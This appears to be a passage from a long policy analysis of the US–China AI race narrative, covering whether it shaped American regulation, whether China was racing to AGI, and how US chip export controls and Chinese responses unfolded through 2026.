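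Two other polls fit this pattern. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reports one, which is weaker evidence because a coalition of artists' organisations commissioned it. In the other, which TIME covered, most of the 1,040 respondents preferred AI development with guardrails, while 63% wanted to ban exports of powerful models to adversaries such as China. Voters appear to accept that there is a contest, and even that America should hold China back, but not that this requires weaker rules at home. Politicians who oppose regulation because of the race can't claim that the public demands it.

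### The race as an argument against regulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), he argues that companies and politicians in both the United States and China use this idea to defeat oversight, and that each country's haste leaves both less safe. He thinks giving up safety rules would be a bad trade-off even for a government that cared only about security, because rivals copy advances within months while the dangers remain.

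Technology companies were citing competition with China to argue against regulation years before ChatGPT. When Zuckerberg testified to the Senate in 2018 after a scandal over Facebook users' data, his prepared notes included the argument that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's second-in-command, made a similar point in 2019. In September 2021, twelve former security officials warned in a public letter that new antitrust laws would help China. Their ties to big technology companies came to light within about a week, according to a timeline by the AI Now Institute. AI Now argues that the race has since also brought AI companies active support from the government.

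Abiri has no trouble showing that people make this argument. It is harder to show that the argument decides anything.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, would have made developers test their most powerful AI models for safety before release. A website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his main stated objection was that it singled out the largest models rather than the riskiest uses. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder law, despite the same warnings about China. Talk of a race may have helped build opposition to SB 1047, but these events don't show that it was decisive.

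Trump's repeal of Biden's executive order on AI is a clear case of justification after the fact. Trump revoked the order on the day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, later said R1 showed that Trump had been right, because Biden's order had hampered American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. But R1 can't have been the reason for the repeal, because the 2024 Republican platform had already promised it, on the grounds that the order held back innovation and spread left-wing ideas.

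In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that America would otherwise lose to China. The ban was a small part of a large tax and spending bill, so the vote doesn't show how many members found that argument convincing. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1.

Trump tried again that autumn, writing that China would "easily catch us" unless one federal standard replaced the rules of 50 states, as Asianet Newsable reported. He suggested adding the standard to the annual defence bill, but Congress left it out. In December he announced a "ONE RULE" executive order instead, again arguing that America's lead wouldn't last without it, according to Raw Story's *'Destroyed in its infancy!' Trump makes major AI policy announcement*. OpenAI and Google had already asked the government to override state laws that spring. They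 cited national security, but also the burden of complying with many different laws, which they would have wanted to avoid even without Chinese competition.

The best evidence that the race changed a decision about regulation comes from May 2026, because there are drafts to compare. Trump was about to sign an order setting up a voluntary system for AI developers to show the government advanced models before releasing them. Officials and banks were worried about the hacking abilities of new models such as Anthropic's Mythos. Hours before the ceremony on May 21, Trump called it off, saying he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" over China, Fortune (2026) reported. On June 2 he signed a narrower order, which asks developers for 30 days of access before release instead of the 90 in earlier drafts, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement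 last month* (2026).

Other explanations for the delay soon appeared. Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites people familiar with the plans, who said several chief executives couldn't come to the ceremony. Mitchell's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (2026) mentions reports that Trump changed his mind after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders. PYMNTS summarises news reports that Musk and Zuckerberg were among those who questioned the order. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* (2026) notes that the industry's advocates feared the order would hurt profits if it slowed the release of new models.

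Scheduling could explain a delay, but not the cut from 90 days to 30. The other explanations are compatible. Executives worried about profits may have talked to the president about China because they knew he would listen. In that case the race narrative changed the order, even though the people who used it had other motives. The change was modest, though, because the system was voluntary from the start.

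The word "mutually" in Abiri's title is harder to defend. China's regulators did relax their rules on generative AI in July 2023, when they dropped a plan to require a licence for every service. Abiri cites scholars who attribute this to the race, but admits that the evidence from China is circumstantial because its officials deliberate in private. The regulators kept security assessments and strict rules on content. The United States was also moving the other way, and Biden issued his order on AI safety three months later. So the two governments weren't then loosening their rules in response to each other.

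One anecdote from 2025 offers Abiri some support. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that its opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. If that was a common experience, American rhetoric may have weakened support for regulation in China without any official there saying so.

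### Military money and chips

The race narrative's influence is clearer outside regulation. The Advancing American AI Act of 2022, which pushes federal agencies to adopt AI, cites the recommendations of Schmidt's commission. The Pentagon's request for AI spending also grew, from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. These figures must cover a narrower range of spending than the $5 billion that Bloomberg Government counted for 2020. The increase was well short of the fivefold rise the commission wanted, and the armed forces would surely have bought more AI anyway, as they do with most useful technologies.

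The October 2022 export controls on chips are the strongest example of a decision that the story changed. The commission had called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment the year before. One of its members, Jason Matheny, later joined the White House and was one of a small group of officials who did the key work on the new rules, according to a WIRED investigation that Transformer cites. The content of the policy also suggests that the story had an influence. A government might repeal a safety rule or buy drones for many reasons, but it has little reason to give up chip sales to a large customer unless it sees that customer as a dangerous rival.

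However, Biden's officials could have adopted the controls without believing in a race to AGI, since fear of China's military would have been reason enough. They adopted them a month before the release of ChatGPT, and the idea of a race to AGI caught on in Washington only afterwards. That idea may help explain why they kept tightening the controls, but not why they started.

Believing in the race also doesn't commit a government to export controls. *Great Power Antinomies* (Phenomenal World, 2025) describes how the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in 2025, which annoyed many national security experts. David Sacks argued that America would win if the world, including China, ran on American technology. Biden's officials had restricted chip exports to win the same race. The narrative made it easier for both administrations to put competition with China first,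 but their policies depended on what they thought winning meant and which companies they listened to.

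## Was China racing?

The Americans who began warning of an AI race in 2017 were right that China was competing, since its government had just said it meant to lead the world in AI by 2030. After the release of ChatGPT, the more specific belief spread through Washington that China was racing to build AGI or superintelligence first. The evidence for this belief was thin at the time. There is more in December 2026, but it is still weak.

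### Was anyone in Beijing racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had warned about race rhetoric in 2018, went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). Some of the reasoning, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), is that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the companies racing to AGI are mostly American ones racing each other.

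In a 2025 article for The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of the Chinese government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close. These advisers thought current methods were a promising step towards it, but probably not enough. China's top leaders had not made AGI a national goal, and it wasn't clear that they wanted it. When Chinese companies produced models close to the best Western ones in 2024, the government responded by pushing harder for businesses to use AI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a giant state project to build AGI.

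China's official plans fit this account. The government's main AI programme, AI+, aims to spread AI through industry, boost the economy and help the country cope with an ageing population. Its text doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does include a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI may also be less ambitious than the English one, since it translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". China's main economic planning body, the National Development and Reform Commission, has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A country can lose a lot by adopting electricity late, but a rival's head start doesn't make that loss permanent.

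Some of China's most prominent scientists also doubt the usual American route to AGI, which is to train ever larger language models on ever more chips. Zhu Songchun heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Both think a true AGI would need to have a body and interact with the physical world. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, a Chinese expert at a meeting in Tokyo said that China had some interest in AGI, but that this interest wasn't driving Communist Party policy or private investment.

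Much of this evidence comes from a small group of people. The Transformer article, for example, draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. But the plans are public, so anyone who reads Chinese can check them.

Paul Triolo, who helped translate the 2017 plan into English, reaches similar conclusions in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025). He writes that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. Officials in Beijing know the American theory of a decisive advantage, but Triolo thinks they probably haven't worked out what follows from it.

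The point about the armed forces is too sweeping, at least for earlier years. Baidu, then at the forefront of Chinese AI, set up a laboratory with a state-owned defence company to improve command systems, according to an essay from Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

Triolo also writes that an arms race to AGI now looks like a self-fulfilling prophecy. But if Chinese leaders hadn't yet thought the matter through, the prophecy hadn't yet come true. Triolo says it could if each government came to believe that the contest was down to one or two companies and steered scarce chips to them, which would give the other government an obvious target.

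### Signs of ambition

Chinese companies are more openly interested in AGI than their government is. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the companies aiming for superintelligence, though the news report they cite is about AGI. In October 2025 NBC News reported that China was starting to talk about superintelligence and that some Americans had noticed. Rendall and colleagues cite this report as a counterexample to their own view that China isn't obviously trying to get there first.

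Transformer plays down these ambitions by comparing budgets. Zhipu has raised about $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. But spending is a poor measure of ambition when a company can't get more money or chips. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power wouldn't make sense for Chinese developers, because they have less capital and fewer advanced chips. If that is their reason, some of them might race if they had more of both.

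Amadori and colleagues say that the Chinese government has also announced an investment of 1 trillion yuan, about $140 billion, in AI and robotics. They cite an announcement by the Bank of China, a state-owned commercial bank, which suggests that the money is meant to finance a whole industry, much of it probably through loans, rather than a single project to build AGI.

According to reports that Amadori and colleagues cite, China has warned its AI leaders not to travel to the United States, out of concern that Americans might press them for confidential information, or detain them and use them as bargaining chips. The warning shows that China considers these people valuable, but it might warn experts in any important industry in the same way. It also suggests fear of the United States more than a hurry to reach AGI.

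Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that a government can act as if it is racing without believing in superintelligence. People who think superintelligence is a fantasy may still want to stay ahead in an important "normal" technology, and that goal can seem to justify some of the same policies. To officials in Washington, a Chinese government that wanted better factories and weapons could look much like one that wanted AGI.

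In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner was more careful than many of his readers about whether China was racing. He predicted what would happen "if and when" the Chinese Communist Party mobilised for the race. The lack of a Chinese race in 2024 counts against anyone who said that the race had already begun, but it doesn't refute his prediction.

### What a secret project would look like

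A government secretly racing to AGI would be unlikely to announce it in a Five-Year Plan, just as the United States didn't publish the aims of the Manhattan Project. Rendall and colleagues allow for this when they write that China doesn't seem to be racing "at any rate in public".

Official plans can also exaggerate a government's ambitions. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), the China scholar Rogier Creemers points out that some phrases in the 2017 plan are there only to soothe rival parts of the bureaucracy. So the grand phrases that a plan includes or leaves out don't prove what the government aims to do.

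How China uses its chips is better evidence, because AGI, as American companies are trying to build it, takes vast amounts of computing power. China has only about a tenth of the world's AI compute, so a large state project would have to take much of it from companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. Transformer found no concerted move by the government to centralise compute, and Chinese companies have gone on releasing models only months behind the American ones. A small secret project could still escape notice. So could one that had found a way to build AGI with far less compute, which isn't absurd given how much DeepSeek did with so little.

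The Chinese government has also encouraged companies to publish their models for anyone to download. If it expected AGI to bring lasting dominance, it would have good reason to keep the best models at home. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. But openness also suits a country that is behind, because it wins users abroad and gives away few secrets. The government could change the policy if Chinese companies took the lead.

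### The plan to lead the world by 2030

The State Council, China's cabinet, was much more open about wanting to lead in AI generally. In its 2017 plan it called AI "a new focus of international competition" and said that China should build a "first-mover advantage". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) gives these targets:

| Year | Aim | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
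| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies and uses | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's primary centre of AI innovation | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

The State Council also wanted AI to strengthen national defence, and wanted military and civilian researchers to share their results. But it admitted that China was behind developed countries in basic theory, algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few leading researchers.

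Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot". The Apollo programme had one clear goal, while the Chinese plan was more like a child's Christmas list. Most of the items were domestic, such as cheaper healthcare for an ageing population and better transport in crowded cities. Triolo and Graham Webster, two of the other translators, thought that bureaucratic politics also played a part. Private companies were leading Chinese AI, and the plan gave the Ministry of Science and Technology a way to stay relevant. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of the Chinese military who also worked on the translation, took the ambition more seriously. She thought that China might well overtake the United States, a view compatible with those of the other translators.

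In October 2018, Xi Jinping told a study session of senior officials that China should occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", as Abiri notes. His statement left no reasonable doubt that the Chinese leadership was competing.

Some Americans claimed much more than this. After the plan came out, there were many "unfounded reports" that China had already overtaken the United States, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). A commentary from the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, accepted that China was still behind overall but called Chinese dominance of AI "not only credible but likely" unless American policy changed massively. American policy did change, so it is hard to say whether that forecast was wrong. New America also points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government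 set any targets, so they would have been competing even without the plan.

### Preparing for "intelligentized" war

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) wanted AI before the 2017 plan appeared. Its strategists use the word "intelligentized" for future warfare in which AI helps to operate weapons, analyse intelligence and make decisions. *AlphaGo and Beyond* (Kania, June 2017) reported that Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, the head of the military's science and technology commission, expected AI to bring about a military revolution. Some Chinese strategists foresaw a battlefield "singularity", after which fighting would be too fast for humans to follow and leaving people in charge of every decision could become a weakness.

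In October 2017 Xi told the armed forces to speed up the development of "intelligentized" capabilities. They already had many projects by then. According to the Hoover Institution, a state-owned defence company tested swarms of 67 drones, then 119, then 200 in May 2018. An exhibit in China's Military Museum showed a drone swarm attacking an aircraft carrier. The United States relies heavily on its carriers, so it was probably the rival the designers had in mind.

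It is much harder to know how well any of this works. Kania (2020) found in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that the weapons China described as autonomous or intelligent mostly built on its existing strengths in drones and missiles. Even a large drone swarm may have little autonomy, and a spectator can't tell how much it has.

Public writing doesn't settle whether China was racing. The Five-Year Plan that began in 2021 called for the armed forces to speed up "intelligentization", but according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, the PLA has not published official guidance on what an intelligentized war would involve, and its definitions are deliberately vague. Researchers therefore rely on the thousands of articles that Chinese strategists have written. RAND (2026), for example, collected more than 100 from 16 PLA-linked journals, published between January 2024 and July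 2025. These articles are good evidence of what Chinese officers and scholars are thinking about, but much weaker evidence of what the PLA has bought or would use, because strategists can recommend weapons that nobody builds.

### Who reacted to whom

Many accounts of China's AI policy begin with AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind that in the spring of 2016 beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a game that originated in China. Two professors who advised the Chinese government on AI later told The New York Times that AlphaGo's matches had spurred politicians to invest in the technology (CNAS 2017). Kania remarks that the PLA usually learns from other countries' wars, but this time learned from a game. The PLA's leaders held seminars on the Lee Sedol match.

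AlphaGo's May 2017 match against the 19-year-old Chinese champion Ke Jie probably didn't inspire the State Council's AI plan, although the investor Kai-Fu Lee credits the match and calls it China's "Sputnik moment". The State Council finished the plan on July 8, about six weeks after the match, which is very little time to write a national strategy. The match may have helped win support for the plan.

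American policy may have mattered as much as AlphaGo. In October 2016 the Obama administration published a national plan for AI research, one of its three AI reports that year, according to CNAS's *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). *As China Marches Forward on A.I., the White House Is Silent*, a New York Times article from February 2018, described China's 2017 plan as remarkably similar to these reports. Kania told the newspaper that the American reports were "seemingly the impetus" for China's strategy.

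The American reports and AlphaGo can't have started China's AI policy, though they probably made it larger and more urgent. The Chinese state had funded AI research since the late 1980s through its 863 science programme. China's Five-Year Plan for 2016 to 2020 called for breakthroughs in AI, according to The National Interest's *China May Soon Surpass America on the Artificial Intelligence Battlefield*. Government departments issued a robotics plan in April 2016, according to the Wilson Center (2017). In May, five months before the first American report, they issued a three-year plan for AI. That plan carried out an instruction from 2015, before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and its stated purpose was to find new sources of economic growth, as CSET's translation of the *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* shows.

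China's State Council wrote in its 2017 AI plan that the major developed countries were treating AI as a way to become more competitive and protect their security, and that China had to seize the initiative. So fear of falling behind helped cause the plan, but that fear came from American achievements and plans. Warnings in Washington about an AI race with China became common only after the plan came out, so they can't have caused it.

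The United States then reacted to China, though slowly. American experts told The New York Times that, six months after the plan, Trump's White House had done little about AI. Concern about China's rise in AI added to the calls for a national strategy, and in February 2019 the administration launched one, the American AI Initiative.

It is harder to say who went first with military AI, because either government can claim to have been responding to the other, depending on how far back it starts. The Hoover Institution essay describes how the Pentagon's Third Offset Strategy, a programme to regain its technological edge with autonomous weapons and machine learning, pushed the PLA to modernise faster. But the Pentagon had started the programme because China and Russia were catching up, partly by building weapons that could keep American forces at a distance. China had been modernising its forces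 for decades, partly by studying how the United States fought.

By the 2020s Chinese leaders were also reacting to American restrictions. One aim of the party leadership's 2024 resolution on reform was to overcome the country's technological chokepoints. The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* argues that American pressure strongly affects how China's state and society approach AI, partly because the Chinese associate science and technology with rescuing their country from foreign aggression. The 2024 resolution and AI+ look much more like a response to American restrictions than a sign that Chinese leaders had come to believe the American story about AGI.

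### The answer for each contest

China was competing in some contests well before others, and in one of them the state may still not be racing:

| Contest | 2017 | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic use | Competing, from behind | Competing | Competing, perhaps ahead |
| Military AI | Competing, mostly in research | Competing, at an unknown pace | Competing, at an unknown pace |
| Frontier models and AGI | No known race to AGI | No known state race to AGI | Companies competing, the state probably not racing to AGI |

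China's government has cared most consistently about the economic contest. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) suggests that China may already be years ahead in using AI in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. In the Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology entrepreneur Alvin Graylin argues that the United States is investing in an arms race while China competes to build useful products and attract developers. The Americans who said that China wanted to win this contest were right, but that didn't mean the United States had to lose.

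American fears about China's military AI had a real basis by 2017 and a stronger one by 2022. China had a declared policy, a clear rival in mind and working prototypes, though nobody has shown that its military AI was growing at the pace of an arms race. When the US imposed chip controls in October 2022, officials who feared the PLA had much better evidence than those who feared a Chinese AGI.

The belief that China was racing to AGI was unsupported when it spread through Washington. Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, told Transformer in 2026 that AI+ closely matched how the Communist Party had imagined the technology six years earlier, as a tool for its economic, political and social goals. If so, the leadership wasn't racing to AGI in 2022, and the success of ChatGPT and DeepSeek hadn't yet changed its mind. The answer is less certain for 2026, because several Chinese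 companies now say they want AGI and the government has begun to mention it. If Chinese leaders decide to race, they already have companies only a few months behind.

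## Did US chip controls feed the rivalry?

US chip controls have probably hurt Chinese AI companies more than anything else the United States has done to compete with China in AI, so they are the best place to look for a policy that made the rivalry worse. They probably sped up China's effort to make its own chips. But China began that effort years before the controls of October 2022, and it has rejected American chips most firmly when the United States was willing to sell them.

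### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export control rules and issues the licences. Before 2022 it mostly targeted named Chinese companies, which could get round the controls by reorganising. In November 2020, for example, Huawei sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). BIS didn't add Honor to its list of restricted companies, so Honor could work with American companies again.

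The 2022 rules instead cover every buyer in China and set thresholds for chip performance. The main measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800, well above the main threshold of 4,800 in place since 2023. BIS also measures performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area, because a buyer could otherwise wire together many small chips that fall under the limit.

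A chip above the threshold needs an export licence. BIS rejects nearly all applications under a "presumption of denial", but under "case-by-case review" an exporter that meets certain conditions has a real chance of approval. The government can therefore reopen the Chinese market to a chip by changing the review policy, without changing the threshold.

The **foreign direct product rule** extends the controls to goods made abroad with American technology. In 2020 BIS used it to stop chipmakers worldwide from using American equipment to make chips for Huawei without a licence. It has since applied the rule to advanced chips for China generally and to some chipmaking machines.

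US limits on chipmaking machines are meant to stop China from making the chips it can't buy. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the United States cut China off first from the best chips, then from the machines and software used to make them, and then from the parts needed to build those machines. Some of the machines come from the Netherlands and Japan, so the US government had to negotiate with both countries.

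The limits on chips and chipmaking machines have opposite effects on Huawei. When Chinese companies can't buy from Nvidia, they have a reason to buy from Huawei. But Huawei's suppliers can't get the best machines, so they struggle to meet the demand.

### What the United States did, and why

The US justified the first rules, announced on October 7, 2022, on military grounds. In *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said it was restricting China's ability to buy and make high-end chips "used in military applications".

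These rules covered only chips that were both powerful and fast at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions that exchanged data more slowly, which it could legally sell in China. The A800 exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the chip it was based on. The H800 was a similarly modified version of the H100.

BIS closed this gap in October 2023. According to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, BIS said the permitted chips could train AI models almost as well as the banned ones. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) explains that the new rule dropped the speed of data exchange from the test, so a chip could no longer pass by exchanging data more slowly. Nvidia then designed the H20, which does far less arithmetic but has fast memory, so it is better at running finished models than at training new ones.

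In December 2024 BIS turned to what Chinese companies needed to make their own chips. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the new restrictions on high-bandwidth memory and more kinds of chipmaking machine. BIS also added 140 Chinese companies to its Entity List. The official aim was still to limit China's ability to make advanced chips for military use.

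Chinese companies could also get American chips through other countries, and in January 2025 the Biden administration tried to stop this with the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners faced no limits on chips, most other countries faced some, and China, Russia and a few others could expect a refusal. The rule also covered the trained parameters of the most advanced closed models. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

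In spring 2025 the Trump administration began requiring a licence for the H20 chip, citing the risk that buyers would use it in Chinese supercomputers. In August it approved sales in return for 15% of the proceeds. Supporters argued that the sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

In December 2025 Trump went further and announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has more than six times the H20's total processing performance. The following month the Bureau of Industry and Security began reviewing applications to export the H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. Its under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). Exporters had to show that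 the sales wouldn't leave American customers short of chips, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the product. TSMC makes these chips in Taiwan, so they had to enter the United States on the way to China, and the US government charged a 25% tariff on them.

In November 2026 the administration issued a new rule to address the problem that the Diffusion Rule had tried to solve. It requires a licence for chips that the exporter knows will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. "Significant" means a combined performance score of more than 12 million, or only about 760 H100s. Sites that share their work over a network count as one. Existing data centres above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now also need a licence,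 though many American-owned buyers are exempt.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said its 2026 rule was meant to stop companies from using remote access to get round the existing controls. But the press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), also calls the chips "super intelligence" chips. This may be only a new label, since the phrase appears where one would expect "artificial intelligence", but Chinese officials could reasonably conclude from it that the American government thinks it is racing for superintelligence. The 2022 announcement gave them much less reason to think so.

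The United States tightened its controls in 2023 and issued the 2026 rule in response to companies finding ways around the earlier rules. It could have taken both steps even if China's government had done nothing. They look more like closing loopholes than responding to a rival's build-up, although the US government wanted to close the loopholes because it saw China as a rival.

### What China did after each step

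| US step | What followed in China |
|---|---|
| October 2022: limits on chips and machines | Companies bought A800s and H800s. In 2023 the government restricted exports of gallium and germanium. |
| October 2023: A800 and H800 restricted | Companies bought H20s. The government set up its third chip fund in 2024. |
| December 2024: limits on memory and more machines | The government banned some mineral exports to the United States and opened an antitrust case against Nvidia. |
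| January 2025: Diffusion Rule | No clear response before the rule was dropped in May. |
| Spring 2025: limits on the H20 and chip-design software | China agreed to resume the magnet exports it had restricted in April, and in July the United States lifted the software limits. |
| August 2025: H20 sales approved | Officials questioned the H20's security and effectively blocked another Nvidia chip. |
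| January 2026: H200 sales allowed | Customs officials blocked the chip. The government later let small numbers in. |
| November 2026: limits on remote access | Too early to say. |

The order of events doesn't prove that one caused the next. The antitrust case against Nvidia is easier to link to US controls than most, because China opened it a week after the December 2024 controls. In September 2025, China's market regulator announced that Nvidia had broken conditions it accepted in 2020. The Congressional Research Service sees this as an attempt to make Nvidia supply better chips. If so, China was using the law to get more American technology while discouraging companies from buying the H20.

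China's response to the H200 was the most surprising. Officials told companies not to buy it unless they had to, according to *BIS Export Policy Shift*, an article by Introl, a company that installs data-centre hardware. Even David Sacks, who had argued for selling American chips to China, said China was "rejecting" it, according to a headline in Roy (2026), *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*. In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

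In August China began to license imports of Nvidia's H200 chips case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries. The United States had apparently allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland, James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. Hong Kong was the obvious place for them, but it doesn't have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

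*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026) cites Reuters reporting that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but it then stopped shipping them without saying why.

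An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026, and about a fifth of all the compute that ChinaTalk estimates China can use. A government desperate to reach AGI first would probably not leave them in storage. China's leaders seem to care more about not depending on the United States, even when this slows their own companies.

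### Did the controls slow China down?

Chinese developers say a shortage of chips holds them back. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of money. The Chinese government has also reportedly asked the United States to relax its limits on high-bandwidth memory, which suggests that Chinese factories cannot make enough of it.

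More evidence came in November 2026 from anonymous sources familiar with two Chinese developers. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3.1 Pro is the best open-weight model, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its rival Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month but missed the date, and the new rule could push the release into 2027.

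Longer gaps between releases would leave Moonshot further behind on average. Kimi started about two months behind the best closed models, and its lag grows until the next release. The average lag is about five months if the next model comes after six months, and about eight if it comes after a year. So even if each new model catches up as far as Kimi did, losing overseas chips would add about three months to Moonshot's average lag. Other Chinese companies might release good models in the meantime, but many of them rent chips abroad too.

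This evidence has weaknesses. Moonshot's estimate is a forecast that assumes it loses all its overseas chips, but the new rule lets data centres apply for licences. And chips weren't the only reason for Z.AI's delay, which one of the anonymous sources blamed partly on American companies' better defences against distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities.

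In the same month, Z.AI also released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Z.AI says a new design lets the model match others with two or three trillion. If that's right, a chip shortage may delay Chinese companies less than the hardware gap suggests.

The controls had many gaps before November 2026, so the record up to then doesn't show what stricter ones would do. Chinese companies could rent restricted chips abroad, and smugglers brought more into China. Companies could also stockpile chips, and China's 2020 antitrust conditions require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply. GAO, the US government's audit office, explains that BIS tried to limit stockpiling by putting its main rules into force before the public could comment on them. But BIS sometimes then issued temporary general licences that let some sales continue.

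The controls have probably delayed Chinese models somewhat and made them more expensive, but Chinese companies have still stayed within months of the American ones. Whether that counts as success depends on how much a few months matter. They could matter enormously to someone who expects AGI to give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, but they matter much less to someone who worries mainly about weapons that an army will use for decades.

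### Did they make China more self-reliant?

Critics of the controls often point to DeepSeek. It trained V3, the model on which it built R1, on 2,048 H800s. The H800 exchanges data with other chips slowly, so DeepSeek's engineers wrote software to compensate. They set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to manage the traffic. American engineers with unrestricted chips had less reason to do this.

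DeepSeek's work with the H800 is good evidence that restrictions can encourage clever engineering. It does little to show that they made China self-reliant, because the H800 was an American chip that Nvidia sold legally for about a year. It mainly showed that the 2022 threshold was in the wrong place, which BIS had already concluded by the time V3 came out in December 2024. Under the new remote-access rule, which is much stricter, a data centre abroad that rented a cluster the size of DeepSeek's to a Chinese company would be at nearly three times the limit.

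Chinese chips themselves are better evidence. By August 2026 Chinese suppliers dominated their home market, according to James. But foreign chips were barely allowed in, so this doesn't show that Chinese customers prefer Chinese chips. The internet companies that took 10,000 H200s each appear to have wanted more, and the government's warning not to buy H200s suggests that many companies would otherwise have bought them.

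China's AI chip output is uncertain. The US rules of January 2026 allowed sales to China of up to 900,000 H200-equivalents, which Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts at twice China's capacity for the year. That implies about 450,000 from all Chinese makers, half of what Epoch AI expects from Huawei alone. Epoch AI's estimate is probably better because it rests on production data, but even its Huawei figure is under 4% of Nvidia's expected output.

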